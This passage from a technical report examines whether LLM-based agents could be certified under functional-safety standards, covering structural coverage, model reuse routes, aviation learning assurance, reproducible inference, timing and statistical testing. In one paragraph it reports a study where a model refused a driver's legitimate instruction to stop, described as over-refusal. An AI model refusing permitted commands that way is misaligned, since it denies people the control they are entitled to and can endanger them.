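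A deployer can instead build modules around the models. One model could read the maintenance notes and fill in a form with fixed fields, and another could propose a feed rate from the form without receiving the notes. Engineers could then test the two separately. Within each model, however, any part of the input sequence can still affect any other, so a sentence in a note can change how the model handles a temperature reading. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 includes an annex on preventing software elements on one computer from interfering with each other, through independence in memory and in time, but an input sequence has no such partitions.

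Restricted programming languages prevent errors that a compiler might let through, such as using a variable before it has a value. The IEC highly recommends a language subset from SIL 3 upwards, and ISO 26262-6, the software part of the road-vehicle standard, does so at every ASIL. An LLM's inference program can comply. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program of about 700 lines of C that runs small language models, and a team could rewrite something similar under strict coding rules. A fast version for a large model would need far more code, including the libraries that drive graphics processors. Making all of that code comply would be expensive but possible. Even then, the program would carry out whatever calculation the weights define, including a dangerous one.

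A trained model's weights deserve the same scrutiny as a program, although a supplier might argue that they are only configuration data, like the alarm limits that a plant loads into a certified controller. IEC provides for systems that people configure with data, and its guidance in the 2025 draft ranges from fixed functions with settings to open functions that the user programs. Alarm limits adjust a function that the controller already has, but an inference program has no useful function without weights, so the weights belong at the open end of that range.

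Static analysis examines a program without running it and finds faults such as unreachable code or writes past the end of an array. This method works on the inference program. For the weights, the nearest equivalent is a mathematical proof that the output stays within limits for every input in a given range. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several such properties for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. The small reactor network that estimates unreacted ingredient might be about that size.

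An LLM's size is one obstacle to a proof. Another is that a proof needs a mathematical definition of the range of inputs, and "all maintenance notes that mention a leaking valve" has no such definition. Proofs about numerical inputs could help with a restricted agent, but a substantive gap remains for open-ended text.

### What full test coverage shows

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests execute. Code that no test reaches may contain an undiscovered fault or may implement no requirement. The table gives the levels at which IEC 61508-3 and ISO 26262-6 highly recommend each measure and at which DO-178C requires it.

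| Measure | IEC 61508-3 | ISO 26262-6 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run every statement | SIL 2 to 4 | ASIL A and B | Levels A to C |
| Tests take every branch | SIL 3 and 4 | ASIL B to D | Levels A and B |
| Tests show that each condition can change a decision by itself | SIL 4 | ASIL D | Level A |

These measures suit conventional code because its decisions appear as branches. SR-14 is an if-statement, and tests that never included a cold vessel would leave part of it unexecuted. In a neural network, the same decision depends on the values of the weights. A controller with a single neuron is enough to show the problem:

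feed = max(0, w × T + b)

T is the vessel temperature in °C, and the feed is in litres a minute. With w = 0.5 and b = −30, the feed is zero below 60 °C and rises as the vessel warms. With w = −0.5 and b = 50, the feed is 40 litres a minute at 20 °C and falls as the vessel warms, so the ingredient accumulates while the vessel is cold. A single test at 80 °C executes the program's only statement, so the tester can report 100% statement coverage for either version. Both versions output 10 litres a minute in that test and pass.

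An LLM's inference program repeats this kind of calculation billions of times. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree, so one test case can give full coverage. Some LLMs send each token through only part of their weights, and a tester could record which parts had run. But those parts do not correspond to requirements, so the record would not show that nobody had tested a cold vessel.

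Code coverage remains useful for the inference program and for the code that carries out the agent's tool requests, since both contain real branches. To judge the model's behaviour, an assessor would need to know how well the tests cover the possible inputs, but engineers cannot measure this for free text.

### Configuration management

Configuration management records exactly which items make up the tested system, so that nobody installs an untested version by mistake. Downloaded weights suit this well because a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, reveals any change to them. The deployer also has to record the system prompt, the tool definitions, the sampling settings, the inference program and the hardware. The agent's stored notes change during operation, so the deployer has to erase them after each batch or freeze an approved set.

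If the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can change it without notice, nobody at the plant can show that the model in use is the one they tested. A contract for a fixed version would largely solve this if the developer kept that version available for the life of the plant, which may be decades.

DO-178C also calls for the applicant to be able to rebuild the executable program from archived source code. For an LLM, that would mean repeating the training. Only the model developer could attempt this, and the new weights would be unlikely to match the originals exactly.

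### Buying a model as existing software

Most safety projects use some software they did not write. IEC 61508 offers three routes for reusing an existing element, and IEC 62304 has a category for such software, called software of unknown provenance. IEC 61508 also requires every reused element to have a safety manual, which describes the element's functions, configuration and limits of use precisely enough for an assessor to judge a safety function that depends on it.

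Compliant development, which IEC calls Route 1S, means the supplier followed the standard when developing the element. Makers of general-purpose LLMs do not follow it, and a deployer cannot add the missing specification and design reviews afterwards.

IEC's conditions for the proven-in-use route, 2S, exclude nearly all of the experience that millions of people have had with a popular model. The element must have clearly restricted functions, and the record of use must cover one specific configuration under conditions close to the new ones. The experience also counts only if users would have detected and reported the failures. If a chatbot gives someone a bad feed rate for an imaginary reactor, no explosion reveals the error, so the user doesn't report it.

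Experience from real reactors could count toward certification if operators ran the same frozen agent on similar plants and logged every dangerous set-point. Such a record takes years to build, but developers often replace their models within months.

Route 3S, the assessment of a non-compliant development, is for elements whose makers did not follow the standard. The buyer gathers evidence afterwards, and could supply some of it for an LLM:

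| Evidence that Route 3S requires | What the buyer of an LLM could supply |
|---|---|
| A precise specification for the new use | Limits on the outputs, but no full specification for open-ended inputs |
| Design documents that show how the element meets the specification | The general architecture, if the developer publishes it |
| Systematic testing and review of all parts of the design and code | Tests and review of the inference program, and tests of the model from outside |
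| Evidence that unneeded functions cannot defeat the safety requirements | Restrictions outside the model |
| All credible failure mechanisms, with measures against them | A list of known types, such as invented facts, with no proof that it is complete |
| The exact configuration, including the computer | A full record, if the buyer has the weights |

The SIL2LinuxMP project pursued Route 3S for Linux, whose source code and change history are public. A model with published weights gives an assessor much less to examine. The weights resemble a compiled program, and developers usually don't publish the training data or training code, which are the nearest thing to source code.

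### What the deployer cannot see

Each reuse route depends on information that the model developer holds. According to Feakins and colleagues, a car manufacturer could previously require a supplier building a machine learning model to follow good practice from data collection to testing, but the buyer of a general-purpose LLM cannot require this of its developer.

For the reactor, the deployer does not know which process safety texts the developer trained the model on, or how many of them contained errors. If the deployer wants to test the model on a published accident report, it also does not know whether that report was in the training data. If it was, the model may reproduce the report's conclusions and still fail on a similar accident that nobody has written about. The deployer can reduce this problem by creating new test cases with its own simulator.

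Training decisions can cause problems because the developer made them for a different market. Feakins and colleagues tested four LLMs on 30 spoken commands for highways, intersections and parking, using Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's speech into vehicle commands. One model refused an instruction to stop. The researchers relate this to over-refusal, a tendency to turn down legitimate requests that comes from the model itself rather than the car's software. A needless refusal that would waste a few seconds in a chat could leave a car moving after the driver has told it to stop.

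The developer's internal tests might be the most valuable missing evidence, because they include failures. Published reports on models typically cover subjects such as programming, mathematics and misuse, but a plant engineer would want to know how often the model misreads a decimal point and whether the last round of training made this worse.

Published weights let the deployer freeze the model and examine it, but they do not show how the developer made it. A few developers release more. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models. A deployer could search that data for the accident report, but the search would not show that anyone had chosen the data with chemical reactors in mind.

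Some developers also exclude safety-critical uses. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3 prohibits uses that risk death or injury, including the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies and heavy machinery.

A developer could close part of this gap by showing its data records and test results to an assessor in confidence. EASA advises aviation authorities to ask what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. But the developer would take on extra work, and perhaps liability, to serve a small number of customers.

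### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation has done more than most industries to work out what could replace the requirements that learned software does not meet. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis that explains why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. The proposed remedy is to control data and training as strictly as DO-178C controls code.

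EASA calls this learning assurance. In a concept paper from 2024, the agency defines it as planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with inputs that were not in its training data. EASA draws the process as a W. It takes the usual V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other, and adds a second V for data and learning. For the small reactor network, the steps would be roughly these:

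1. The team writes the requirements and defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the component has to work. This might be a vessel temperature of 20 to 120 °C and a feed of 0 to 20 litres a minute, with high feed rates only in a warm vessel.
2. It sets requirements for the data, such as accuracy, known origin, correct labels, protection against corruption and coverage of the whole domain.
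3. It collects the data and divides them into three independent sets, one for training, one for adjusting the model during development and one for the final test.
4. It trains the network and keeps records that let an auditor trace the finished version back to its data.
5. It measures performance on the test set, estimates how well the result will carry over to new inputs and checks that small disturbances do not upset the output.
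6. It converts the network into the form that runs on the plant's computer, shows that the conversion has not made it worse and tests it in the complete system.

EASA wants the estimate for new inputs as a numerical bound. Statistics supplies a simple one. If a model makes errors at a rate ê on n independent test cases, its true error rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, no higher than

ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

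For 10,000 test cases and 99% confidence, the second term is about 1.5 percentage points. The bound holds only if the test cases come from the same distribution as the inputs the plant will later produce, which is why so much of learning assurance concerns the data.

In the 2024 paper, EASA initially accepts supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, only below levels A and B, which cover the most critical functions. It accepts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D.

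A joint aviation standard from SAE International and EUROCAE has a similar limit. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation of the draft, the first issue stops at level C and covers only supervised models that no longer learn once in service.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. They then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The function is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision.

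None of the new European material is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The joint standard missed its June 2026 target after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The responsible committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

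### The AMLAS method

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021, covers similar topics but isn't tied to one industry. Its six stages produce a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) for the learned component.

The team first uses the hazards of the whole system to work out what the learned component must contribute to safety. In the second stage, it turns that contribution into measurable requirements. For the reactor network, one might be that the estimate of unreacted ingredient never falls more than 5% below the true value. In the third stage, the team justifies the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The fourth stage covers choosing and training the model.

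In the fifth stage, the team verifies the model with data that the people who trained it have not seen. Finally, the team integrates the model into the system and checks that the assumptions behind the earlier stages hold in operation.

For each stage, AMLAS provides an argument pattern that the team fills in with its own evidence. An assessor can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether a 5% error is small enough when the cooling is weak. AMLAS has no upper limit like aviation's level C, but it also does not convert a finished argument into a SIL. The method addresses supervised learning. In 2025, researchers adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

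### Whether a model pretrained on web text fits

LLM training does not fit exactly into any of these categories. Predicting the next token resembles supervised learning because the text supplies the answer. But that answer is only what somebody wrote next, which is a poor label for a safe feed rate. Developers usually add reinforcement learning afterwards, which the first issue of the joint aviation standard excludes. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027. EASA's proposed rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI, including LLMs, to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

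The data requirements are a greater obstacle than the labels for types of learning. The deployer cannot trace the web text used for training to its origins, show that it represents the reactor's operating conditions or prove that the test data are independent of it. When data come from outside, EASA lets an applicant treat a later point in the data's history as the origin, but the applicant has to explain how the source was managed up to that point. Only the model developer could give that explanation for an LLM.

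The strongest case for certifying an LLM would treat the purchased model as raw material. The deployer would train it further on labelled reactor data, follow learning assurance for that stage, and test the result on new cases from the simulator. These tests would provide evidence about the finished model, including whatever remains from its original training. This might be enough at a low level of criticality for an agent with a fixed list of numerical inputs. If the agent reads free text, however, its original training still largely determines how it responds to inputs unlike the test cases, and the deployer has no evidence about that training.

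Feakins and colleagues met the same limit when they drafted a safety argument for LLM-controlled steering. They relied on choosing a model, evaluating it and adding guardrails, the stages a deployer controls, for the part on whether the model behaves as people intend. They judged the available solutions incomplete.

EASA may soon allow a narrow exception. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the draft covers LLMs and would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality, with careful evaluation of their performance. An applicant could then rely more on testing such a model and less on records of its training, but only for functions whose failure would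 do little harm.

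## Repeatable output and bounded response time

An applicant who relies mainly on testing a model, as EASA's draft would allow, needs the model to behave in service as it did in the tests. Engineers often express this as a demand for deterministic software, and a common objection to LLMs is that they fail it because the same question can produce two different answers. People use "deterministic" for at least four properties, which the standards treat differently.

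| Property | What it means for the reactor agent | Where the standards ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same readings and notes always produce the same feed rate | IEC 61508-3, Annex C, as a property of testing |
| Predictability | An engineer can work out beforehand what feed rate a new set of readings will produce | IEC 61508-3, Annex C, as a property of the software's architecture |
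| Stability | A slightly different reading, or a reworded note, changes the feed rate only slightly | EASA's learning assurance, but not IEC 61508 as a general rule |
| Timeliness | The feed rate arrives before a deadline | IEC 61508-3, which highly recommends testing response times at every SIL |

Conventional code often lacks stability, and this is acceptable. Under requirement SR-14, for example, the feed may jump from zero to its normal rate at 60 °C because the specification includes that jump. The assessor needs to know where the jumps are.

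Annex C is only guidance, but The 61508 Association builds it into its guide for assessors. The annex grades the evidence for each property by rigour. R1 covers evidence without firm acceptance criteria, such as tests chosen by judgement. R2 requires objective criteria, such as a coverage figure, and R3 requires systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 for SIL 3 where available, and the highest available grade for SIL 4.

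### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

Sampling is the most familiar source of variation and the easiest to remove, by setting the temperature to zero. At higher temperatures, a program computes the "random" numbers for the draw from a starting value, the seed, so fixing the seed can repeat the draw.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Many LLMs use a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Anything less than halfway there rounds back to 1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

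(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

In the first line, the two small numbers together are just large enough to survive the rounding. In the second, each disappears separately.

An LLM adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition can depend on how busy the server is, because servers process requests from several users together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the graphics processor has idle capacity, so it splits the sum between two of its units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, the units are already busy, so a single unit computes each sum from left to right. The two orders can round differently, so other users' requests can change the result even though their text does not enter the calculation.

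Most of these tiny differences have no effect, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same score. Yuan and colleagues show two runs of one model that chose different tokens for this reason. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. If "12" and "15" were that close as feed rates, a rounding error could determine which one the model outputs. The model then continues from that token, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

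Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Results varied most for a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit arithmetic removed the variation on that test and nearly removed it on others. A plant should therefore treat replacing a broken graphics card with a newer type as a change to the tested configuration.

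Unannounced updates to a hosted model can also change its answers. Even if a contract fixes the weights, the developer may move them to other processors or install new server software, and either can change the rounding again.

### Reproducible inference

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, showed that changes in batch size were the main cause of variation at temperature zero. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a processor's parallel units finish their work, but repeating one large multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time unless the batch size changes.

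In the main experiment, the company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The fix was to rewrite the routines that sum numbers so that they add in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

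Two widely used open-source inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added such a mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, which makes sampling above temperature zero repeatable too. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as beta and lists the models its developers have tested, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

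These modes do not yet cover every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server splits a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in every comparison under vLLM's mode. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, the scores from one configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 between different ways of splitting the prompt.

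Qin and colleagues then built their own inference program and proved mathematically that the server's workload cannot change the scores. Annex C grades this kind of systematic reasoning R3, although they assumed, without proving it, that some parts, including the compiler, work correctly. Their deliberately narrow definition of determinism does not require the output to be correct or the server to finish a request.

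How much repeatability slows a server depends on what other requests it is handling. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests, only one of which needed deterministic output. The whole batch had to use slower, rewritten routines, which cut the server's throughput by 56%. Newer methods keep the fast routines and hold the batch at a constant size. *BlockLock* (2026) does this, as do Zhao and colleagues, who pad the batch with dummy entries. In one of Zhao and colleagues' measurements, a step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with the rewritten routines and 32.6 with padding. Their guarantee does not extend to different hardware or software versions.

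A reactor agent that needs one answer a minute could easily tolerate any of these slowdowns. If the deployer runs frozen weights on the plant's own computer, handles one request at a time and clears stored calculations between requests, most causes of variation disappear even without a special mode. A deployer can therefore provide repeatable output today, at least for a model with published weights.

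### Repeatable but unpredictable

Repeatability is useful in a safety case. Investigators can replay the exact inputs that preceded an accident and see the agent produce the same dangerous feed rate. A developer who changes the prompt can tell whether a different test result comes from the change or from chance. The agent's errors also fit the definition of a systematic failure better, because the same readings always lead to the same error.

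But the same inputs rarely recur. Suppose the agent receives only five readings, each with 1,000 possible values. That makes 10¹⁵ combinations, and testing one a second would take about 32 million years. A conventional controller has just as many possible inputs, but a reviewer can see that one comparison in the code treats every temperature below 60 °C alike, so a few tests can represent all of them. Nothing justifies grouping an LLM's inputs like this, so a test at 41.3 °C doesn't establish what the agent will do at 41.4 °C. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), on AI in manufacturing, also treats safety and repeatable behaviour as separate properties.

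A study of machine safety shows that wording can matter a great deal. Under ISO 13849-1, engineers determine the required performance level of a safety function, from a (lowest) to e, by asking whether the possible injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they can avoid it. A fixed chart maps the answers to a level, so two engineers who agree on the answers must reach the same result.

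*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), from Innotec, a TÜV Austria group company, tested six models on this task, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek Reasoner. One set of 100 scenarios used the standard's vocabulary. In a second set of 100, a safety engineer described hazards in factory-floor language, such as "hands inside a nip area during setup". The study tried six kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

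With the standard wording, every model got at least 92% right when the prompt included the chart's rules. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but left out the rules, accuracy ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99% for GPT-5 mini. With the engineer's wording, accuracy without the rules fell by up to about 30 percentage points, and including the rules recovered much of the loss.

Repeating identical prompts changed the results by only 3 to 5%, which the study attributes to the providers' systems. For the prompts without rules, rewording could therefore do far more damage than nondeterminism did, and perfectly repeatable software would not have prevented it.

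Extra context could also mislead the models. Some prompts included similar past cases from a database. If one of these described a hazard as "scarcely possible" to avoid, a model sometimes raised the required level for the new scenario by applying the same phrase to it, even though people could avoid the hazard there. A reactor agent that looks up old maintenance notes could make the same kind of mistake.

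The study is limited because one engineer wrote all the reworded scenarios and developers have since released stronger models, which may well lose less accuracy. A higher average would help with drafting risk assessments that an engineer then checks, but an assessor could not use it to predict which of next year's phrasings will fail. The study advises industry to use the model only to answer the three questions, and then to work out the level from the chart. Ordinary code can do that second step predictably, so the model only has to read the free text.

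### Worst-case execution time

A correct response can still come too late to prevent a hazardous event. IEC 61508 defines the process safety time as the interval between a failure in the equipment or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The sensor, the software and the valve must together respond within that interval. From SIL 2 upwards, the standard highly recommends software designs with a guaranteed maximum time, such as a program that repeats a fixed cycle.

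The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take on given hardware for any permitted input. For a small controller, an analyst can find the longest path through the code, with a maximum number of repeats for every loop, and add up the time for each instruction. An LLM's response time is roughly

t = t_prompt + n × t_token

where t_prompt is the time to process the input, t_token the time to generate one token and n the number of tokens in the answer. With a fixed limit on the length of the sequence, each pass through the model involves a limited amount of arithmetic. The difficulty is n, because generation normally ends only when the model outputs a special token that marks the end. At 20 milliseconds a token, the 9,000-token variation that Yuan and colleagues found would amount to three minutes. An agent that can call tools may also go round its loop any number of times.

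A token limit caps n, but it can also cut an answer short, so that a feed rate of "12" arrives as "1". The program that reads the answer should reject any request without a proper ending. Reasoning models need particular care because they may use up the whole limit before they reach the answer.

Even with a limit, engineers usually have to measure the time per token, because graphics processors are too complex and too sparsely documented for the analysis they would use on a small controller. Measurements can miss the worst case. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) simulated a car in which an LLM warns a learner driver or applies the brakes. They limited answers to 30 tokens and timed three sizes of Llama 3 on a workstation, 300 times each. The longest times were 186 milliseconds for the model with 1 billion parameters, 250 for 8 billion and 613 for 70 billion. They set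 these times as deadlines, but the models still missed some of them in the simulated drives. In those drives, the program called the model every 100 milliseconds while the car's situation kept changing. At 18 metres a second, the fastest speed in the scenarios, a car travels 11 metres in 613 milliseconds.

Industry benchmarks also allow some late answers. For safety-critical tasks, *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), which compares computers for cars, reports the time within which 99.9% of runs finish. At ten runs a second, about one run every 100 seconds would take longer. For its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmark uses only 90%, because it does not classify the task as safety-critical.

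A timeout with a safe default gives a firmer guarantee. An ordinary program starts a timer when it calls the model and takes a fixed action if no valid answer arrives in time. The system's response time no longer depends on the model, and engineers can analyse the timer and the fallback like any other code. In the driving simulation, the fallback could be emergency braking or pulling over. On the reactor, it would be to shut the feed and run the cooling at full power. Keeping the last set-point would be simpler, but it could leave the feed open after a cooling failure. The timer must expire early enough for the valve to close and the remaining ingredient to react safely.

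This works only if the equipment has a safe state that it can reach quickly from any other state. The feed to a reactor can usually be stopped at any moment, whereas a car that brakes hard in fast traffic may cause a collision. Frequent timeouts would also interrupt production, and operators might respond by lengthening the timer.

Running a small model on site removes network delays and competition from other users, and it shortens each pass through the model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of LLMs in control systems, calls response time the dominant practical constraint and describes a common arrangement in which remote servers do the heavy reasoning and local systems handle time-critical actions. But faster models can be less accurate. In the driving simulation, the smallest model was the quickest and failed to make the car stop at the stop sign. Its prompt specified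 the speeds and distances at which to warn or brake, so the model only had to compare a few numbers, which ordinary code could have done in microseconds.

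## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

Even if an agent is repeatable and responds on time, its deployer still has to show how often its answers are dangerous. For conventional software, IEC 61508 accepts careful development in place of a measured failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider this a gap, because part of the safety function's numerical target applies to the software. They know of very few projects that have adequately demonstrated to an assessor that the software meets its part of the target.

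DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software built to a given level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, defend this position by citing aviation's safety record. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service when they wrote, and in nearly 30 years nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that followed the guidance but failed to implement its requirements. This record excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software did what its requirements specified but the requirements were wrong.

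This record does not apply to an LLM agent, because nobody used those development methods to build the model. The deployer has no full specification, no design to trace and little knowledge of the training. Testing normally confirms the results of careful design, but here it has to provide almost all the evidence for the claim.

### Testing without a failure

Suppose an agent fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). A tester chooses a small probability α of passing an agent whose rate is only just unacceptable, and makes the test long enough that e^(−λT) is no greater than α. Taking logarithms gives

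T ≥ −ln(α) / λ

For a function that acts on demand and fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), −ln(α) is about 3, so the tester needs about three times as many hours as the average time between failures that the claim implies. The table applies both formulas to the upper limit of each SIL, the least demanding figure that still qualifies.

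| Level | Failure-free hours (95%) | The same in years, on one plant | Failure-free demands (95%) | Failure-free demands (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 342 | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,420 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,200 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The plant manager would need the 3 million hours in the second row to claim one dangerous excursion in a hundred years, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour. An agent that took over the reactor's pressure trip, which requires a PFD of about 0.0011, would need to handle about 2,700 demands without a failure. A real reactor produces at most about one demand a year, so nearly all of the 2,700 would have to come from a simulator or a test rig.

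These tests also reject many good agents. An agent that fails at half the permitted rate passes only 22% of the time, because the test is long enough that one or two failures are likely. Even an agent with a tenth of the permitted failure rate fails the test about one time in four.

### What one failure costs

If the tester allows for one failure, the condition becomes e^(−λT)(1 + λT) ≤ α, and λT has to reach 4.74 instead of 3. SIL 1 then takes about 474,000 hours, and SIL 2 takes 473 demands instead of 299. Allowing a second failure raises the SIL 1 figure to about 630,000 hours. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the general formula for any number of failures.

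The tester has to choose the number of permitted failures before the test starts. If the tester plans for 300,000 hours, sees a failure and then extends the test to 474,000 hours, a bad agent gets two chances to pass. An agent with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

This arithmetic also holds only if nobody repairs the fault. As Daniels and Tudor explain, a repair changes the software and resets the count to zero, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. Developers can sometimes justify this when the repair affects one small module of a program, but hardly ever for an LLM, which has no such modules. The deployer would have to either discard the test hours or leave a known dangerous fault in the agent, which an assessor is unlikely to accept.

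### Why longer testing does not reach the highest levels

The classic statement of the problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

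Fixing faults as testing finds them does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of a program from which researchers had removed six bugs. They estimated that it would meet the target after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The common faults show up first, which leaves the rare ones for later. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

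Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that people can test much faster than real time. A reactor agent is one such system. Suppose it makes one decision a minute and a computer needs two seconds to simulate each decision. The 300,000 hours for SIL 1 then take 10,000 hours of computing, which 100 copies would finish in about four days. Even the 300 million hours for SIL 4 would take 10,000 copies only about six weeks. The main obstacle for a slow agent is therefore the accuracy of the simulator rather than computing power, because simulated hours count as evidence about the real plant only if the simulator reproduces it closely enough.

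Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should believe after a perfect test. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of another 9,000. A stronger conclusion needs a stronger prior belief. In one example, somebody who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million almost from the start. A good record on earlier projects provides limited support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer should still put the chance of failure next time at one in twelve.

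Conservative Bayesian methods ask the assessor for only a small part of a prior belief and assume the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood mention one from 2013, by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, which combines test results with evidence that the software has no faults. In a simplified version, the assessor judges that the program never fails dangerously with probability θ. Otherwise, the assessor assumes a failure probability just above the target p, since that is the unacceptable program most likely to survive the test. After n successful demands, the confidence that the program meets its target is at least

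θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For a target of 0.001, an assessor who starts with θ = 0.9 reaches 95% confidence after 747 demands. Starting with θ = 0.5 takes 2,943 demands, about as many as the ordinary formula requires, and θ = 0.1 takes 5,140. A θ of 0.9 is plausible for a page of trip logic that engineers have proved correct. For an LLM that reads free text, even 0.1 would be hard to defend, so the method requires more testing than the ordinary formula.

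Belief in a simple program can still make modest test results useful. The chapter *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a system with two channels, which fails dangerously only if both do. Channel A is complex, and random testing can support a failure probability of about 10⁻³ for it, or 10⁻⁴ at best. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect. If P_A is the probability that A fails, P_B the probability that B is imperfect and C the probability that one cause defeats both, the system fails with a probability of at most

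C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

If P_A and P_B are both 10⁻³ and C is 10⁻⁵, the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so testing the complex channel further would achieve very little.

### The proven-in-use figures in IEC 61508-7

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies the same mathematics to software that is already in service. At 95% confidence, it gives 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1, 30 million for SIL 2, 300 million for SIL 3 and 3 billion for SIL 4. For functions that act on demand, it gives 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1, rising to 300,000 for SIL 4. Each of these figures is about ten times the corresponding figure in the table above.

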